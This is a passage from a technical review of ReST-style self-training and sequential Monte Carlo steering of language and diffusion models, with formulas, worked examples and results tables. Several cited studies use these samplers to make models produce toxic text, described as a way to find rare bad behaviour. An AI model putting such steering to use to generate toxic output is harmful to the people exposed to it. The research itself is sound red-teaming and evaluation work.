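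Singh and colleagues saw less sign of lost variety. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that had lost its variety would gain little from extra attempts. The ReST-EM model beat the original at every $k$ they tried, although its lead was usually largest for a single attempt. It also did better with majority voting over 64 attempts, scoring 48.8% against the original's 44.0%.

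These results cover only a few rounds, and longer training could be riskier. If a model finds an unusual solution once in a hundred attempts, 32 samples have a 72% chance of missing it. ReST-EM returns to the original model, which gives lost solutions a chance to reappear. ReST continues from the latest model, and its only similar safeguard is its small share of human data.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this kind of feedback for identity preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairwise human preferences and penalises distance from a reference model. The best policy gives response $i$ the probability

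$$\pi^*_i \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref},i}\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that people prefer $i$ to $j$, $\mu_j$ is the probability of sampling $j$ for comparison, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty. Suppose there are two responses, people prefer the first 75% of the time, and $\beta = 4$. Training then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.7. From an even start, its probability becomes 73%, close to what people want. But if the trained model becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies the odds by 2.7 again. After five rounds the first response has a probability above 99%, although a quarter of human judgements still favour the second.

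Chen and colleagues proved that such loops can collapse onto extreme policies when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current model. If preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, the policy can oscillate instead. They also identified settings that guarantee convergence, which depend on how closely the samples and the reference follow the current model. Their proofs concern preference training, with similar results for the related method DPO. The proofs do not apply directly to filtering, but they give a reason to treat continuing from the latest model, as ReST does, as a risk in long runs.

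### What failed samples could teach

ReST discards all responses below its threshold, which may include useful information about mistakes. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, tested this by setting all of GRPO's negative weights to zero. They trained three small models on 1,800 school mathematics problems. For a model with half a billion parameters, ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy on five English-language benchmarks from 19.8% to 25.6%. Without the negative weights, accuracy fell to 17.0%, and with RAFT it fell to 8.7%. In both filtered versions, the model's responses shrank to almost nothing within 20 steps. A model three times as large did not collapse and reached 36.0% with RAFT, compared with 37.3% for GRPO.

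The scoring may have contributed to the collapse. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correctly formatted one earned 0.1. RAFT kept the best of eight responses to every prompt. When all eight were wrong, it therefore trained the model on a wrong answer, whereas ReST-EM would have discarded all eight.

Xiong and colleagues found that failed samples can also do harm. They started from REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and it did worse than RAFT++ on both models. The largest improvement came from dropping prompts with only wrong responses. GRPO does this automatically, because when all the rewards for a prompt are equal, each one equals the mean and every weight is zero. Also dropping prompts with only correct responses brought REINFORCE to 56.4% and 28.5%, level with GRPO. Failed responses therefore seem useful mainly when the model has also solved the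 same problem, so that training can contrast the two.

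## How are sequential Monte Carlo methods used to steer language models?

ReST changes a model's parameters so that its later samples tend to score higher. SMC steering leaves the parameters fixed. The model generates several drafts in parallel, and the method favours the promising ones as they develop.

### The distribution to aim for

Steering needs a rule for how far a high reward may pull the output away from what the model would normally write. The usual choice is the reward-tilted distribution

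$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $p$ is the original model, $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a larger $\beta$ means a gentler tilt. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 90% and answer B with probability 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, B's share rises to 45%. With $\beta = 0.25$, it rises to 86%.

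RLHF usually has the same target. Developers look for the distribution $q$ that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Solving the formula above for $R$ and substituting the result gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p^*$, so the reward-tilted distribution is the exact optimum. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes this as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about what people prefer.

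RLHF trains one network to approximate $p^*$ for every prompt. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) argue that such a network is less accurate on individual prompts because it is trained to do well on average, and that sampling separately for each prompt avoids this. Sampling is difficult because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, so a sampler has to work without knowing it.

### Extend, weight, resample

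The simplest approach, importance sampling, is to generate $N$ complete texts, weight each by $\exp(R/\beta)$, and draw one in proportion to the weights. This wastes computation when good texts are rare, because it finishes every bad draft. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that produced the samples. At a divergence of 10, measured in natural logarithms, $e^{10}$ is about 22,000.

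SMC uses the weights while the texts are still being written. Each of its $N$ particles is a partly written text. The program adds a token to each particle and multiplies the particle's weight by a factor that reflects how promising the longer text looks. It then resamples by drawing $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and makes the weights equal again. Resampling may produce several copies of a particle with a high weight, which then continue in different ways. The program repeats these steps until every text is complete.

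Resampling adds randomness of its own, so programs often wait until the weights have become uneven. They measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\hat N = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of $1/0.52$, or about 1.9. A common rule is to resample when this number falls below half the number of particles, which is two here, so the program would resample. It would not resample with a threshold of one third, which Loula and colleagues give as an example. Resampling draws four particles, which on average include 2.8 copies of the first and 0.4 of each of the others.

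There is also a 24% chance that all four draws pick the first particle. All four particles then share the same opening, and no later step can change it. This collapse is a basic weakness of SMC, and it gets worse when a few particles hold nearly all the weight.

*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed SMC steering to make language models obey constraints. In one example, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. A program that only blocks forbidden tokens can write "infl", which is short enough, but then has no natural way to finish the word within the limit. SMC steering can block tokens too, but it also multiplies the particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. If that probability was 2%, the weight shrinks to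 a fiftieth, and the particle will probably disappear at the next resampling.

Beam search, an older method, also keeps several drafts, but it looks for the single most probable text, which tends to be short. With a large beam, it completed the same prompt with just "no". Lew and colleagues say SMC steering takes about as much computation as beam search, partly because particles with the same opening can share stored computations. To slow the collapse, their program extends each particle in several ways and samples from the results without replacement.

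### Judging an unfinished text

A program can check word length after every token. Most reward models, however, score complete texts, while resampling has to happen midway. A twist function deals with this by estimating the future reward from a partial text. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, brought the idea to language models with rewards of this kind. The ideal twist is an average over all the ways in which the original model might finish the text:

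$$\psi^*_t(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)\,\big|\,y_{1:t}\big]$$

When the model itself supplies the next token, the particle's weight is multiplied by $\psi_t/\psi_{t-1}$. The last step uses the true reward instead of an estimate.

The ideal twist is an average of the exponentiated reward, so it favours openings with a chance of an excellent ending. Suppose $\beta = 0.25$ and there are two openings. The first leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the second always leads to 0.6. Their ideal twists are 27.8 and 11.0, so the first opening gets 2.5 times the weight, although its average reward is lower.

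Nobody can calculate this average exactly for real text, so Zhao and colleagues trained a network to approximate it. Their method raises the twist on the openings of texts sampled from the target and lowers it on openings that the current twist makes more likely. A poor twist leaves the final target unchanged because the last weight corrects for it. But it can cause the program to discard openings that would have ended well, so the program needs many more particles to get a good sample.

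Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, using it to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Developers need such samples to find and correct rare bad behaviour, and ordinary sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to produce enough of them. SMC with learned twists came close to exact sampling from the target distribution. When the twists also guided the choice of each token, the method needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling no longer made much difference. They acknowledge that the same technique can steer a model towards harmful text as easily as away from it.

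SMC also estimates $Z(x)$, which makes it possible to measure how far any trained model is from the reward-tilted distribution. In a similar toxicity task, PPO came slightly closer to this target than the twisted sampler did in the direction of KL divergence that PPO minimises (0.98 against 1.11). PPO did worse in the other direction, which penalises a model for missing parts of the target (1.32 against 1.07), because it had concentrated on some of the target's outputs and neglected others.

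### What comes from Doucet's earlier work

Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith published the bootstrap filter, the basic version of SMC, in 1993 and used it to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Doucet did not invent SMC, but he later worked with Gordon, who co-edited his 2001 book.

In 2000, Doucet, Simon Godsill and Christophe Andrieu published a general account of these filters. It covers the choice of proposal, the distribution from which a program draws each particle's next step, and identifies the one that makes the next weights vary least. Zhao and colleagues derive the corresponding proposal for language models, though they do not cite the 2000 paper. They do cite the 2001 book and several papers that Doucet co-wrote, including these four:

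- *Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (2006, with Pierre Del Moral and Ajay Jasra) extended SMC from data that arrive over time to any chosen sequence of distributions.
- A 2010 paper on smoothing, with Mark Briers and Simon Maskell, is one of their sources for twisted SMC.
- *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods* (2010, with Andrieu and Roman Holenstein) used SMC as a component of another family of samplers. Zhao and colleagues rely on its analysis of SMC in their proofs.
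- *Controlled sequential Monte Carlo* (2020, with Jeremy Heng, Adrian Bishop and Deligiannidis) learns twist functions over repeated runs. They cite it for the connection between twisted SMC and reinforcement learning.

The other papers on ordinary language models have different sources. Lew and colleagues cite nothing by Doucet and build on a 2004 book by Del Moral and a resampling scheme by Paul Fearnhead and Peter Clifford. Loula and colleagues refer readers to a textbook by Nicolas Chopin and Omiros Papaspiliopoulos for the general method. Doucet has influenced this line of work unevenly, through statistical research that he and his co-authors wrote for other purposes.

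### Code, queries and molecules

Loula and colleagues extended SMC steering to checks that are too slow to run on every possible next token. A fast check, such as a grammar, limits which tokens a particle can add. Slow checks run only on the particles, and often only at the end of a line or clause. In the data-science task, the program runs the code written so far on a test case and drops particles whose code causes an error. The other tasks were to write database queries, to state a robot's goal in a formal language, and to write formulas for drug-like molecules.

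They used ten particles and Llama models with 8 billion parameters, or 70 billion for data science. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy, except that the molecule task uses a standard index of drug-likeness:

| Task | Model alone | All checks, no resampling | Full SMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goals | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Molecules | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Data science | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
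| Database queries | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The middle column uses the same checks and weights as full SMC, so the difference between the two is the effect of resampling. Resampling helped on three tasks and made no difference to database queries. On those three tasks, SMC also let smaller models beat ones more than eight times their size. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but that does not include the extra computation needed to write ten drafts instead of one.

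These checks are rules and tests, which are more dependable than a reward model trained on human judgements. The results are good evidence that SMC can enforce requirements a program can verify, but weaker evidence that it can steer a model towards vaguer aims, such as being helpful.

### Steering diffusion language models

SMC also suits discrete diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text over many steps. Each particle is a partly masked text, and the program can resample the particles between steps. The network predicts all the missing tokens at once, so the program can estimate a particle's future reward by filling in the remaining masks and scoring the result.

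*Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (Ou, Pani and Li, 2025) builds on Doucet's 2006 paper and focuses on the choice of proposal. It also tests on toxic text, with a model that produced it only 0.8% of the time. With eight samples, best-of-N reached 6.3%, and SMC with the model's own proposal reached 26.7%. Using the gradient of the reward to guide each step raised this to 95.0%, and training a separate network as the proposal raised it to 100%.

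A second toxicity classifier, not used in the steering, flagged more of the original model's texts than the first classifier did, but fewer of the gradient-guided ones (86.3%). Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the classifier that served as the reward. The trained proposal did well on both classifiers but reduced variety, with the share of distinct words falling from 57% to 44%.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct use of Doucet's work. Particle Gibbs, one of the algorithms in his 2010 paper with Andrieu and Holenstein, runs SMC repeatedly. After each run, the program picks one particle and keeps its whole history, from the fully masked text to the finished one, as a reference. In the next run, the reference always survives resampling and competes with new particles that start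 from scratch. The new particles can replace early choices that a single run could not undo. Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein proved that the samples converge on the target distribution as the number of runs grows, even with only two particles. For text, convergence also requires accurate estimates of future reward.

Dang and colleagues generated 300 short texts per setting and measured how many met the goal. One unit of budget is the cost of writing a single text:

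| Goal and method | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 64 | Budget 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text: best-of-N | 3.3% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 53.0% |
| Toxic text: SMC | 5.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Toxic text: particle Gibbs | 2.3% | 91.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Grammatical text: best-of-N | 73.0% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Grammatical text: SMC | 49.7% | 83.3% | 89.0% | 92.7% |
| Grammatical text: particle Gibbs | 75.3% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |

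SMC did much better than best-of-N on toxic text, which the model rarely writes, but worse on grammatical text, which it writes 31% of the time without steering. When texts with the desired property are common, generating several and keeping the best may be enough. The case for steering is stronger with long texts. At 512 tokens and a budget of 64, best-of-N produced grammatical text 0.33% of the time, compared with 58.7% for particle Gibbs.

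The comparison somewhat favours particle Gibbs, because Dang and colleagues report its best settings at each budget, and best-of-N has no such settings to tune. The results were more mixed with a second diffusion model, where best-of-N produced more grammatical text at budgets of 4, 16 and 64.

The methods are still changing. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control With Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth found errors in earlier formulations that bias the final estimates. Their corrected version uses a more elaborate form of SMC to limit collapse, and it consistently beat best-of-N and basic SMC at steering toxicity and fluency.

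### Doucet's own paper on steering

Doucet is the sixth of nine authors of a recent paper on steering with SMC, *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments are on images, molecules and physical systems, not language. The paper studies guidance, a common way to make an image generator follow its prompt more closely. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference. This is meant to sample from a particular blend of the two distributions, but generally does not. Skreta and colleagues derived weights that correct the error. A particle gains weight faster where the two predictions differ more, and SMC resamples the particles according to their weights.

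On prompts that ask for two objects in two different colours, the share of correct images rose from 16% to 27%. That test used only eight prompts, and the corrected method generated 64 images for every one it kept. Without further changes, the collapse left all the images in a batch nearly identical. Weakening the weights and resampling only during part of the process helped, but a batch of 1,024 images still contained only about 16 distinct ones.

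Others have applied similar corrections to text. In *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Lee, Jeha and colleagues report strong control with lower perplexity than ordinary guidance, meaning that the text was more natural as measured by a language model. A follow-up, *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2025), shares several authors with the original paper, but Doucet is not one of them.

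### Steering compared with ReST

ReST and SMC steering both shift probability towards high-reward outputs, but they distribute it differently. In the earlier example, five translations have rewards of 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 and start out equally likely. A ReST threshold of 0.8 leaves only the last two, with half the probability each. A reward tilt with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the five translations about 1%, 2%, 9%, 24% and 65%. The average reward is 0.90 either way, but the tilt keeps every translation possible and favours the best one over the second best.

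ReST uses extra compute in advance, for sampling and training, and afterwards each output takes no more compute than before, whereas SMC uses extra compute for every output. ReST's first round on the German–English data drew 16 million samples. SMC with ten particles writes nine extra drafts per output, so it would pass that number of extra samples after about 1.8 million outputs. This comparison leaves out ReST's training and SMC's calls to the reward model, and it assumes that the outputs are equally good. SMC also needs training in advance if it uses learned twists or trained proposals.

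SMC can switch to a new reward without retraining the language model, which helps when users want different things or when a constraint applies to a single request. ReST is better suited to a stable preference that applies to millions of outputs.

Extra computation also affects SMC and best-of-N differently. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions, best-of-N behaves like a reward-tilted distribution whose $\beta$ shrinks as $N$ grows, so larger batches rely more on the reward model. Samplers such as SMC keep $\beta$ fixed and use extra computation to get closer to the same target. Faria and Smith tested this with a different sampler, which repeatedly rewrites the end of an answer and accepts or rejects the change. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate with more computation, but this sampler did not.

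A fixed target limits the damage from a faulty reward model but does not remove it. The reward model in the ReST experiments sometimes gave a translation a higher score for repeating a sentence. If such an error adds 0.2 to the reward and $\beta$ is 0.1, a perfect sampler overweights the faulty translation by a factor of 7.4 relative to the others. Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 reduces that factor to 1.5, but it weakens the effect of real improvements just as much.
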